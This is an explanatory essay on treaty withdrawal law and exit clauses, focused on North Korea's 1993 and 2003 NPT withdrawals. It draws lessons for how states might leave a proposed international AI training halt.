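# How states leave treaties and international bodies after adverse findings, and what this means for an AI halt

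## What the law says about leaving a treaty

A state withdraws from a treaty or an international organisation by formally ending its membership. Most withdrawals attract little notice, but those that do tend to involve a state leaving, or threatening to leave, after an international body has ruled against it or taken an emergency decision it dislikes. North Korea announced in 1993, and again in 2003, that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Iran has threatened for two decades to do the same. In 2020 and again in 2025, the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization (WHO). The Philippines left the International Criminal Court while the court's prosecutor was looking into killings in the country's drug war.

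These episodes are also relevant to proposals for an AI halt, an agreed stop to training AI systems above a set limit. An international body would need the authority to announce the start of the halt, and a government that disliked the announcement could respond as these governments did. How much that prospect would weaken the body depends partly on politics, but the law sets the terms on which a state can leave.

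### Findings, declarations and referrals

An adverse finding is a formal conclusion by an international body that a named state has broken its obligations. In an emergency declaration, the body formally states that a danger exists but accuses no state of a breach. The WHO made such a declaration about the new coronavirus in January 2020.

A state's gain from leaving depends on whether it is accused of a breach or objects to an emergency declaration. A government in breach may leave to continue the forbidden activity or to escape the penalty. A government that objects to an emergency declaration faces no charge, and disputes the body's competence, cost or fairness instead. North Korea and Iran left or threatened to leave amid adverse findings, whereas the United States objected to how the WHO had handled an emergency. The Philippines fits neither description well, since it faced an inquiry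 that had not yet reached a conclusion.

A referral passes a finding to a body with more power, usually the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The nuclear field has the most developed procedure. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute requires inspectors to report any non-compliance to the director general, who sends the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it and must report the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the agency's history up to that year.

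The Statute sets no deadline for the report. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, an article on the procedure, the board can take the later steps together or one after another, and the interval can be long. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but voted to report it to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026 (Stephanie Liechtenstein, Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Even then, sanctions looked unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes on the Council. A state that expects a referral may therefore have a year or more to bargain over it, and can use a threat to leave as leverage.

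### Three ways out

The general rules for leaving a treaty are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980). A state can leave only in a way that the treaty itself or the convention provides for.

States usually leave a treaty through its withdrawal clause. Article 54 lets a state leave as the treaty's own provisions allow. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) reports a survey of 142 agreements, 60 per cent of which had such a clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Most clauses require some months' notice, and few require a reason. The state's duties continue during the notice period, and Article 68 lets it revoke its notice before the exit takes effect. A state must normally leave the whole treaty or none of it, so an NPT member cannot drop only the inspections and keep its claim to peaceful nuclear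 cooperation.

Article 54 also lets a state leave at any time if all the other parties consent. This is seldom useful in a treaty with many members, because one objection blocks the exit.

Under Article 56, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on leaving unless the evidence shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

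This wording leaves unresolved a disagreement among the jurists of the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention. As Helfer recounts, Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed in 1957 that a treaty with no exit terms should normally last until all its parties agree to end it. Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by type. He listed trade agreements, alliances and the founding treaties of international organisations as treaties states could leave, and treaties of peace, disarmament or boundaries as ones they could not. The drafters could not agree on the lists and fell back on the "nature of the treaty", which they did not define. An AI halt with its own supervising organisation could arguably have gone on either list, so the halt's drafters have good reason not to leave the question of exit to Article 56.

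North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, concluded that no party could leave. It reasoned that the drafters had omitted an exit clause deliberately, since they had included one in comparable treaties of the period. It added that the rights belong to a country's people and that a change of government cannot take them away. The UN Secretary-General also concluded, under Article 54, that North Korea could not leave without the consent of every other party. Denmark wrote that it did not consent. North Korea seems to have accepted that it was still bound, since in 2000 it submitted a long overdue report under the covenant.

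International organisations have been less strict about members leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and in the 1950s the Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states left the WHO, whose constitution has no withdrawal clause. Helfer notes that these states soon returned, accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation, and paid part of the dues for the years they had missed.

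Whichever route a state takes, Article 70 releases it from performing the treaty only from the date its exit takes effect, and preserves the obligations and legal situations that arose while it was a member. Lawyers can still hold the state to these obligations years later. After Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights, for instance, the Inter-American Commission decided that it could still hear complaints about acts the government had committed before the exit took effect. Under Article 43, a state must also still meet any obligations that general international law imposes on it independently of the treaty. In Helfer's view, these rules discourage states from quitting to escape responsibility for past violations, or from quitting and breaking the rule the next day. They offer much less protection against a state that is willing to wait out the notice period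 and then do lawfully what the treaty used to forbid.

### The NPT's withdrawal clause

Article X(1) of the NPT is the best-known withdrawal clause in arms control, and several of the cases depend on its wording. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the text kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", subject to conditions. The state must decide that its "supreme interests" are in danger because of "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty covers. A trade dispute or a change of government would not obviously qualify. The state must also give three months' notice to all the other parties and the Security Council, stating what those events are.

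Most of this clause comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests above ground, according to *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). Bunn, an American diplomat, and Timerbaev, a Soviet one, both helped negotiate the NPT. For the 1963 treaty, Britain and the United States had wanted a list of specific grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another party or a test by a country outside the treaty. They had China in mind. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any country could drop obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he did not want a text that hinted at China. The two sides compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events." When the two superpowers reused the clause for the NPT, they added the requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons.

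The text does not settle who judges those reasons. The words "if it decides" suggest that the withdrawing state does, and Helfer observes that arms control treaties generally leave the decision to that state. At the 2005 NPT review conference, the United States called withdrawal a "sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev consider this inconsistent with what American negotiators said in the 1960s. They argue that requiring a state to send its reasons to the Security Council makes sense only if the Council and the other parties may weigh them. They also note that Egypt told the negotiating committee that withdrawal should not be left to a state's absolute discretion. Brazil wanted more grounds for leaving but found little support.

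The drafting record supports outside review less strongly than Bunn and Timerbaev suggest. When Brazil asked why the Security Council should receive the notice, the American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate said that hearing directly from the departing state would help the Council do its job. In the replies that Bunn and Timerbaev quote, neither delegate claimed that the Council could reject a statement of reasons as inadequate. The Council's power to act comes from the UN Charter and depends on whether the withdrawal threatens the peace. Using that power requires nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so a state with poor reasons can probably leave unhindered if one of the five is willing to veto action against it.

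Article X also has no provision for reactors and nuclear material that a withdrawing state acquired as a member in good standing. The European Union proposed in 2005 that these should stay under safeguards after the state leaves, and Bunn and Timerbaev agreed. The review conference ended without adopting this or any other proposal on withdrawal.

### Why states write exit clauses

Helfer explains that negotiators put exit clauses in treaties they want to last because governments sign without knowing how circumstances will change or how the other parties will behave. An exit clause insures them against that risk. More states will ratify a treaty if they can easily leave a bad bargain, and they may accept deeper commitments than they otherwise would.

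*Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, develops this idea for international organisations, where the risk comes less from outside shocks than from being outvoted. The paper divides an organisation's members into a core that can win a vote and a weak group that cannot. "Weak" refers only to voting position, so a rich country with unusual preferences can be weak too. Suppose that membership is worth *b* to a weak state when it joins, and that the core can later adopt policies that make the weak state worse off by *x* and the core better off by the same amount. If the weak state breaks away without a legal right to do so, it loses *w* through disruption and damage to its reputation.

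If the weak state has neither a veto nor an exit right, it will accept any *x* up to *b* + *w*, because leaving would be worse. The core can therefore make it worse off by *w* than if it had never joined, and a state that expects this will stay out. With a free right to exit, the weak state leaves once *x* exceeds *b*, so the core keeps *x* from going higher and joining is safe. The weak state would do even better with a veto, since it would keep all of *b*. The core would rather grant an exit right than a veto, because an exit right leaves it more room to adopt the policies it wants.

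In this model, no member needs to leave or threaten to, because the core members can judge for themselves how far they can go before others would leave. Daßler and colleagues conclude that we should be slow to dismiss an exit clause as unimportant just because no member has used it. The American planners of the International Monetary Fund understood this in the 1940s. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans) quotes a State Department adviser who expected the small members' right to leave to act "as a brake" on the large ones.

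The theory predicts that exit clauses should be more common where a member can be outvoted, and the data fit this. In the working paper's sample of organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, 41 per cent of those that decide by unanimity have an exit clause (39 of 94). The share is 57 per cent among the 122 that decide by majority with one vote per state, and 77 per cent among the 48 that weight votes, usually in favour of powerful states. After controlling for subject matter, differences in power and several other factors, the predicted probability of an exit clause is almost 70 per cent for organisations that do not require unanimity and about 40 per cent for those that do.

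This is a correlation, and the authors do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses. Founders choose both at the same time, for reasons that are hard to observe. Missing data also cut the sample for the fullest analysis from 264 organisations to 171. Still, the simpler view that exit clauses only guard against unforeseen events does not easily explain the pattern, because states that can veto decisions face such events too. *Insuring the Weak* (2024), the published version, covers organisations founded up to 2005 and also found that vetoes and exit rights act as substitutes.

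Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to want a way out of an AI agreement too. This evidence suggests that a body that could declare a halt by majority vote would face particular pressure to offer a withdrawal clause. But the clause that persuades a wary state to join also lets it leave when the body rules against it. Helfer adds that states that expect their partners to withdraw have less reason to invest in compliance themselves, so the damage can begin before any state leaves.

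The insurance model also includes the gain that a state makes by breaking away while the others remain bound. As long as membership is worth more than that gain, a free exit right protects the weak state and the organisation holds together. If the gain is larger, the state leaves even when the core asks nothing new of it. Daßler and colleagues note that security agreements are especially prone to this problem. A state that wants a nuclear weapon, or a decisive lead in AI, could easily gain more by leaving than membership offers, and moderation by the supervising body would then do little to keep it in.

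## North Korea, 1993 to 1994: a withdrawal announced and suspended

On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's board backed a demand to inspect two sites that North Korea wanted to keep closed. North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT, and the board still found it in breach on 1 April. The announcement therefore came before the adverse finding, though accounts of the episode often treat it as a response to one.

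### The plutonium account

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made this a condition for supplying power reactors. The treaty allowed eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), before North Korea submitted its declaration on 4 May 1992, the IAEA officially knew only of a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test assembly. (DPRK stands for North Korea's official name, the Democratic People's Republic of Korea.) The declaration added a 5-megawatt reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, two much larger reactors under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory". The laboratory was actually a reprocessing plant, where technicians dissolve used reactor fuel and extract the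 plutonium.

Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and it must be separated from the rest of the fuel before anyone can make a bomb from it. North Korea said it had separated plutonium at the laboratory only once, in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods, and had obtained about 100 grams, too little for even a crude weapon. More runs could have produced much more, so the inspectors set out to check whether there had been only one.

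Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, explains how inspectors estimated when North Korea had purified plutonium. They wiped the insides of the laboratory's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium, and sent the traces for analysis. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, gradually decays into another element, americium-241. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a trace indicates the time since purification. The results suggested separate purification runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

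The inspectors also compared the declared plutonium with the waste. Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, variants of the element with different weights, in proportions that depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should therefore contain the same mixture. At Yongbyon, the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium that North Korea had presented. In a Security Council briefing that the IAEA (1993) published, its director general, Hans Blix, compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves that did not match. The mismatch meant that there should be more plutonium somewhere to match the waste, and more waste to match the plutonium.

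These analyses could not show how much plutonium was missing. Albright describes two scenarios that the inspectors considered. North Korea would have gained a few tens of grams at most if it had reprocessed extra fuel from the old research reactor, but it could have several kilograms if it had used fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor. Albright drew on intelligence as well as the inspections to put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He cautioned that such estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to guess too low.

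North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. It supplied few operating records to support these claims. Some American and IAEA officials thought they might explain a few discrepancies, but not the glove-box measurements.

North Korea had allowed those measurements without objection. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from an American government laboratory, a former inspector recalls that the agency had only just gained access to the technique through its work in Iraq. The North Koreans did not know what the samples could reveal, so they let inspectors wipe whatever they liked.

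### The special inspection and the notice to withdraw

Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. According to Blix, a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite photographs showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. One was an outdoor site with a layout much like that of a waste site the inspectors knew near Baghdad. North Korea had since covered the Yongbyon site with earth and planted trees and shrubs on it. The other was a building whose lower storey had been hidden behind banked-up soil. Two IAEA officials had visited this building in September 1992, before the agency received the pictures. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment inside.

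Blix first asked for access informally because he thought North Korea would find that easier to accept. In May 1992 North Korea had invited IAEA officials to see any site they wished, declared or not, and at a meeting in Vienna that November Blix asked for a visit on those terms. North Korea did not refuse outright, but it later insisted that both sites were military and objected that the agency was using another country's intelligence.

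On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), permits one when the information a state has provided is inadequate for the agency to fulfil its responsibilities. The agency normally needs the state's consent to enter additional locations. But if the board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to allow entry without delay, even while a dispute continues. The agency had never asked for a special inspection of an undeclared site.

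The board met in closed session and saw the satellite pictures. On 25 February it decided, without a vote, that access was essential and urgent, and asked Blix to report again within a month. (Fischer gives North Korea's deadline as three months, but the resolution has no such term.)

North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors. The United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a joint military exercise, and North Korea's supreme commander had declared a "state of semi-war". On 12 March North Korea announced its withdrawal, calling the exercise a rehearsal for nuclear war and accusing "some officials" of the IAEA secretariat of using fabricated American intelligence to open up its military bases. It also complained that nobody was inspecting American nuclear weapons in South Korea, although Washington had announced their removal.

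In the same statement, North Korea predicted that if it refused the inspection, the United States would take the matter to the Security Council and seek "collective sanctions", so it evidently expected a referral when it gave notice. It also said its position would stand until the United States ended its nuclear threats and the IAEA secretariat became impartial again. These conditions made the notice partly a way to open negotiations.

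Blix replied the same day that both the treaty and the safeguards agreement remained in force during the notice period, so the announcement was no reason to delay inspections. North Korea still refused to receive the teams. On 19 March Blix warned that he would have to report non-compliance if it kept refusing, and offered to discuss arrangements that would protect legitimate military secrets. North Korea then offered to consult about implementing the safeguards agreement, but would not discuss special inspections. Blix took the offer as an apparent admission that the agreement still applied.

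In its resolution of 1 April, the board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. North Korea had breached the agreement by denying access to the two suspected waste sites and, since giving notice of withdrawal, by refusing ordinary inspections. The board did not find that North Korea had built a weapon or was building one. It referred the case to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

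### The Security Council's response

In January 1992 the Council's members had declared that they would take "appropriate measures" if the IAEA notified them of a violation. Apart from the unusual case of Iraq, North Korea was the first test of that promise. The Council adopted *Resolution 825* on 11 May 1993 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to honour the NPT and comply with its safeguards agreement as the board had specified on 25 February. It also asked Blix to continue consultations and urged other states to encourage North Korea to respond.

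For the moment, the Council imposed no sanctions and set no deadline, even though the withdrawal would take effect in a month. China could have vetoed a stronger text. The IAEA's board could reach its finding on technical evidence, and did so despite the exit notice, but the Council had to decide what consequences North Korea would face. The lack of sanctions left the United States to bargain with North Korea directly.

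### The suspension of 11 June

The two sides met in New York from 2 June. Robert Gallucci, an assistant secretary of state, led the American delegation, and Kang Sok Ju, first vice minister of foreign affairs, led the North Korean one. North Korea wanted a joint statement that included American support for Korean unification and a promise not to interfere in its internal affairs, according to South Korean diplomatic files described in the Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's NPT Withdrawal Declaration Triggers US-South Korea 'Emergency'*.

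Quinones (2008), the American note-taker, recalled in *VOA Note #13* that Washington feared other states would follow if North Korea left the treaty. He thought Kang was delaying to extract last-minute concessions. By the evening of 10 June, Kang had won nothing beyond what Gallucci had offered that morning, and the United States still wanted North Korea to remain in the treaty and maintain full safeguards. Kang's colleague Li Yong-ho broke the deadlock by proposing that North Korea "suspend" its withdrawal.

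In the DPRK and United States' *Joint Statement* (1993), issued one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea said it had unilaterally decided to suspend its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". The NPT has no procedure for suspending a withdrawal. North Korea could have revoked its notice but kept it in reserve, and in 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The two governments also agreed on principles including assurances against the use of force, respect for each other's sovereignty, and the "impartial application" of full safeguards.

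The United States gave up little in most of this. Quinones notes, for instance, that it already promised other NPT members not to use nuclear weapons against them first. It made a more significant concession in private after the press conference, when Kang told Gallucci that North Korea's military would block further progress if the Americans kept using the term "special inspection". Gallucci agreed to leave it out of future statements and agreements. This account comes from Quinones, who was writing fifteen years later, but he was one of the four people present, and the agreement the two countries signed in 1994 avoids the term.

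President Clinton welcomed the suspension as a "first but vital step" in his *Statement on Nuclear Nonproliferation Talks with North Korea* (1993). *Reprieve but not a pardon*, an article in Arms Control Today, judged that the suspension bought time without solving the problem. In *Clinton Must Press Ahead to End North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Fisher (1993) saw "little comfort" in it.

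### A "unique status"

North Korea then argued that the suspension had given it a unique status. It made the claim in a foreign ministry memorandum, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Dated 20 April 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). North Korea reasoned that only a temporary, voluntary act had stopped its withdrawal from taking effect on 12 June 1993, and it therefore considered the safeguards agreement "as good as suspended" from that date. It would accept only inspections that preserved the "continuity of safeguards", meaning that inspectors could service cameras, check seals and confirm that nobody had moved the declared material, but could not re-examine what North Korea had done before 1993.

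This was a weak legal argument. The safeguards agreement lasts as long as North Korea is a party to the NPT, and North Korea was still a party because it had suspended its withdrawal. North Korea also invoked the Vienna Convention rule that lets one party suspend a bilateral treaty after a material breach by the other. It alleged that the IAEA had committed such a breach by inventing discrepancies and relying on forged intelligence, but the first discrepancies came from the agency's own samples.

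The IAEA never accepted the claim but partly accommodated it in practice. In May and August 1993 its inspectors went to Yongbyon only to service surveillance equipment. The memorandum also quotes Blix telling the Security Council that talks in February 1994 had settled what the next inspection would cover without discussing its legal basis. It quotes an American official acknowledging North Korea's "unique status". North Korea chose these quotations to support its case, but they are consistent with the limited visits that took place.

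According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, Blix had told the board by December 1993 that such limited safeguards could no longer provide any meaningful assurance that the declared installations were in peaceful use. Inspectors visited all seven declared facilities in March 1994, but North Korea refused to let them take wipe samples from the glove boxes at the reprocessing plant, the test that had exposed the discrepancies in 1992. It explained in a memorandum that new samples would let the agency raise the old inconsistencies again. The board found further non-compliance, and on 31 March the Council, in a statement by its president, again asked North Korea to let the inspectors finish their work.

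### The fuel unloading and the exit from the IAEA

Inspectors could also check North Korea's past activity by examining the fuel still inside the 5-megawatt reactor. North Korea maintained that nearly all of this fuel was the original load from 1986. If so, the country could not have removed enough fuel to extract plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors could measure a few hundred rods from known positions to find out how long the fuel had been there and whether it had replaced an earlier load.

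On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the agency that it had already begun to unload the reactor, without the measures the agency had asked for. It let inspectors watch the rest of the work but not select rods. It offered them samples from the storage pond instead, but there they could not tell which part of the reactor a rod had come from. Albright reports that North Korea had spoken of taking two months, but it was working around the clock with a fast new machine, and almost half the fuel was out by 27 May. On 2 June Blix told the Council that the agency's ability to establish past diversion had been "seriously eroded".

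The United States broke off its talks with North Korea the next day and began to seek sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them. On 10 June the IAEA's board suspended its non-medical technical aid to North Korea, which was worth about $250,000 a year in total. Three days later North Korea left the agency. The exit had little legal effect, because a state can belong to the NPT without belonging to the IAEA, and the agency considered the safeguards agreement still binding. North Korea denied that the agreement still required it to admit inspectors, but it let those at Yongbyon keep watching the spent fuel.

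North Korea had warned that sanctions would mean war, and the United States seriously considered military action, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*. Former President Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang and met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung. On 22 June Clinton announced that North Korea would freeze its nuclear programme while negotiations continued, and that the United States would suspend its drive for sanctions. Kim died on 8 July, but the talks resumed in August.

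### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the *Agreed Framework* on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its 5-megawatt reactor, its reprocessing and fuel plants, and its two unfinished larger reactors, to let the IAEA monitor the freeze, and eventually to dismantle all five facilities. It also agreed to remain a party to the NPT.

In return, the United States promised to organise a consortium that would supply two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material than North Korea's own designs. Fischer puts the expected cost at $4 billion, with South Korea paying more than half, and the target date at 2003. Until then, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil. It also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons, and both governments agreed to ease trade restrictions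 and work towards diplomatic relations.

The agreement postponed the dispute that had started the crisis. North Korea had to take whatever steps the IAEA considered necessary to verify the 1992 declaration before it received the reactor project's key nuclear components, but not until a significant portion of the project was complete. Observers took this to mean that the IAEA would wait at least five to seven years to see the suspected waste sites. The agreement did not require North Korea to rejoin the IAEA.

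### Whether the threat paid

According to Fischer, American critics of the Agreed Framework complained that North Korea had obtained modern reactors, free oil and progress towards recognition by stopping something it should never have started. They expected other states to copy it. The sequence of events partly supports them. After giving notice of withdrawal, North Korea obtained a series of high-level talks with the United States, and the special inspection that had provoked the notice never took place.

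But the threat to leave did not secure the reactors by itself. North Korea first asked for help in switching to light-water reactors in July 1993. Gallucci called the request an unexpected curveball, though he also saw it as progress towards non-proliferation. The United States did not commit to supplying the reactors until October 1994. By then North Korea had unloaded fuel containing, by Albright's estimate, about 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five weapons. The effects of the threat and the fuel are hard to separate, because North Korea's doubtful standing in the treaty made the fuel more alarming. Still, the threat brought talks and vague assurances in 1993, and the expensive promises came after North Korea had unloaded the fuel.

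Supporters of the agreement could point to the plutonium North Korea did not make. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor the freeze. Fischer writes that the larger of the two Yongbyon reactors was due to be finished in 1995 and could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. If it had started on time and run at that rate from 1996 to 2002, it would have made 280 to 350 kilograms. North Korea might well have finished it late or run it badly, but even a tenth of that amount would have far exceeded the plutonium in dispute in 1993.

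The United States and its partners also delivered less than the terms suggest. Builders began pouring concrete for the first reactor only in August 2002, and the key nuclear components were not due until 2005. When the agreement collapsed, North Korea had received years of fuel oil but no working reactor.

The freeze applied only to the plutonium facilities. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attributes the agreement's collapse, eight years after it was signed, to suspicions that North Korea was also working on enriched uranium, the other route to a bomb. The spent fuel from 1994 was still in the country, so North Korea could return to it once the inspectors had gone. The IAEA also never resolved the questions about North Korea's original 1992 declaration. *Report by the Director General to the General Conference* (Blix, 1996) described no progress even on preserving the information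 needed to check it. By the end of 2001, seventeen rounds of technical talks had failed to resolve the main issues.

In Fischer's judgement, the United States decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, as long as the North separated no more. Eight years without new plutonium probably justified accepting that uncertainty, since China opposed sanctions and, as Fischer observes, the critics had no credible alternative. The IAEA had more reason to be unhappy, because its board had upheld its right to inspect an undeclared site and the first state to refuse such an inspection had won a delay of at least five years.

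## North Korea since 2002: the exit and its unsettled legal status

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT with almost immediate effect. The treaty's other members have never decided whether it legally left. Some official texts describe it as a former party, others as a party in breach, and many use wording that fits either view.

### The collapse of the Agreed Framework

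The 1994 agreement broke down over uranium enrichment, which its freeze did not cover. In early October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, held talks with North Korean officials. On 16 October the United States announced that the officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. North Korea later denied having admitted this. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, so the American suspicion was well founded, though the visitors could not establish how far the work had got by 2002.

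The IAEA's fact sheet describes what followed. The agency faxed North Korea on 17 and 18 October to ask for information and offer talks, but got no reply. In November KEDO, the consortium responsible for the promised reactors, decided to stop fuel oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. On 29 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution insisting that North Korea answer. The foreign minister, Paek Nam Sun, wrote back that the agency was being unfair and that his government could not accept the resolution.

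On 12 December North Korea told the agency that it would lift the freeze the next day because oil deliveries had stopped. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, asked it to leave the seals and cameras alone until experts could agree how to move from the freeze to ordinary safeguards. North Korea began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras on 22 December, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. They left on 31 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

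The board met on 6 January 2003 and warned that North Korea would be in further non-compliance unless it took all the required safeguards measures. RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that ElBaradei had mentioned Security Council action as a last resort. The next day North Korea repeated its 1994 warning that sanctions would mean war, while Washington offered to talk but ruled out further concessions. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 10 January.

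As in 1993, the announcement followed a demand from the board and came before the formal adverse finding. But in 1993 North Korea had kept some of the inspectors' equipment running while it bargained. By January 2003 it had removed the equipment, expelled the inspectors, and told the agency it was restarting its reactor.

### One day's notice

North Korea declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal in a statement reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*. It argued that in June 1993 it had only announced a moratorium on withdrawing, for as long as it considered necessary, and that the United States had since abandoned its promises to stop nuclear threats and hostility. One day of the three-month notice period had remained when the moratorium began, so the withdrawal would take effect on 11 January.

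North Korea added that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" at this stage. Reporters at the UN asked its ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, why a country with a peaceful programme needed to leave. According to the United Nations record, he replied that the United States had systematically violated its 1993 and 1994 commitments not to threaten his country with nuclear weapons. On 22 January the state news agency, KCNA (2003), gave a longer explanation, which said that North Korea had joined the NPT to remove the American nuclear threat and solve its energy problem.

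North Korea's argument that it needed to give only one more day's notice is weak. Article X does not provide for suspending a notice, and a state that revokes one has to start the three months again. The argument therefore works only if the 1993 suspension was not a revocation. The United States cannot easily call it one, because it accepted the word "suspend", which North Korea had proposed, in a joint statement. But North Korea also owed notice to every other party and to the Security Council, and the United States could not waive their three months' notice.

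North Korea's position also conflicts with the purpose of the notice period. Bunn and Timerbaev explain that three months give Council members time to consult, find out what the withdrawal would mean and negotiate a response. If a state could pause its notice with one day left, it could resume it a decade later and leave the next day. In 2003 the Council's president, Jean-Marc de La Sablière of France, received North Korea's letter on the morning of 10 January. He expected consultations "sometime next week", as UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003) reported. By North Korea's count, its withdrawal would have taken effect before the Council first discussed it.

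The reasons North Korea had to give for withdrawing are a further problem for its argument. Its 1993 notice cited the Team Spirit military exercise and the partiality of the IAEA's inspectors. In 2003 it complained that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was preparing a pre-emptive strike. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that if North Korea was completing the old notice, it had to rely on the old reasons, which were ten years out of date. To rely on the new ones, it needed a new notice and another three months.

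They also consider the 1993 reasons inadequate from the start. The two allies had held such exercises many times, the exercises did not involve nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They argue that the inspectors' alleged bias did not relate to the treaty's subject matter. This last argument seems hasty, because the NPT requires its non-nuclear members to accept IAEA inspections, and real bias in those inspections would surely relate to the treaty. North Korea's claim was weak because it had little evidence of bias.

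Requiring a fresh notice would at most have delayed North Korea's exit. If 10 January counts as the start of a new notice period, the three months ended on 10 April 2003. Two days before that date, du Preez and Potter (2003) wrote in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* that they expected the exit to take effect then and the treaty's membership to fall from 188 to 187. Bunn and Timerbaev accept that the notice period ended long ago. It is still unsettled whether a notice with inadequate reasons has any effect. North Korea may never have left if other parties can reject its reasons, but if the departing state is the judge of its own reasons, it left in April 2003 at the latest.

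### From the referral to the first nuclear test

On 12 February 2003, during the disputed three-month notice period, the IAEA's board declared North Korea in further non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. North Korea claimed that it had owed the agency no cooperation since 11 January. Even if that were correct, it would still have had to answer for cutting the seals and expelling the inspectors, because it did both while it was a party to the treaty.

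The Council held consultations on 9 April, the day before the longer notice period ended, but only expressed "concern" and said it would keep following developments. The United States had wanted an agreed statement, but China and Russia blocked it, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Bunn and Timerbaev attribute the Council's inaction to Chinese and Russian insistence on negotiation and to the likelihood of a Chinese veto. The invasion of Iraq had begun three weeks earlier, and a North Korean ruling-party commentary of 29 March referred to avoiding "the miserable fate of Iraq". A government with that fear was unlikely to change course because of a statement. A stronger response might have deterred it or confirmed its fears.

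China then hosted the Six-Party Talks, which brought together the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. In a joint statement of September 2005, North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT at an early date, in exchange for aid and security guarantees. But on 9 October 2006 it tested a nuclear device. Other governments had had 45 months to act between the withdrawal announcement and the test.

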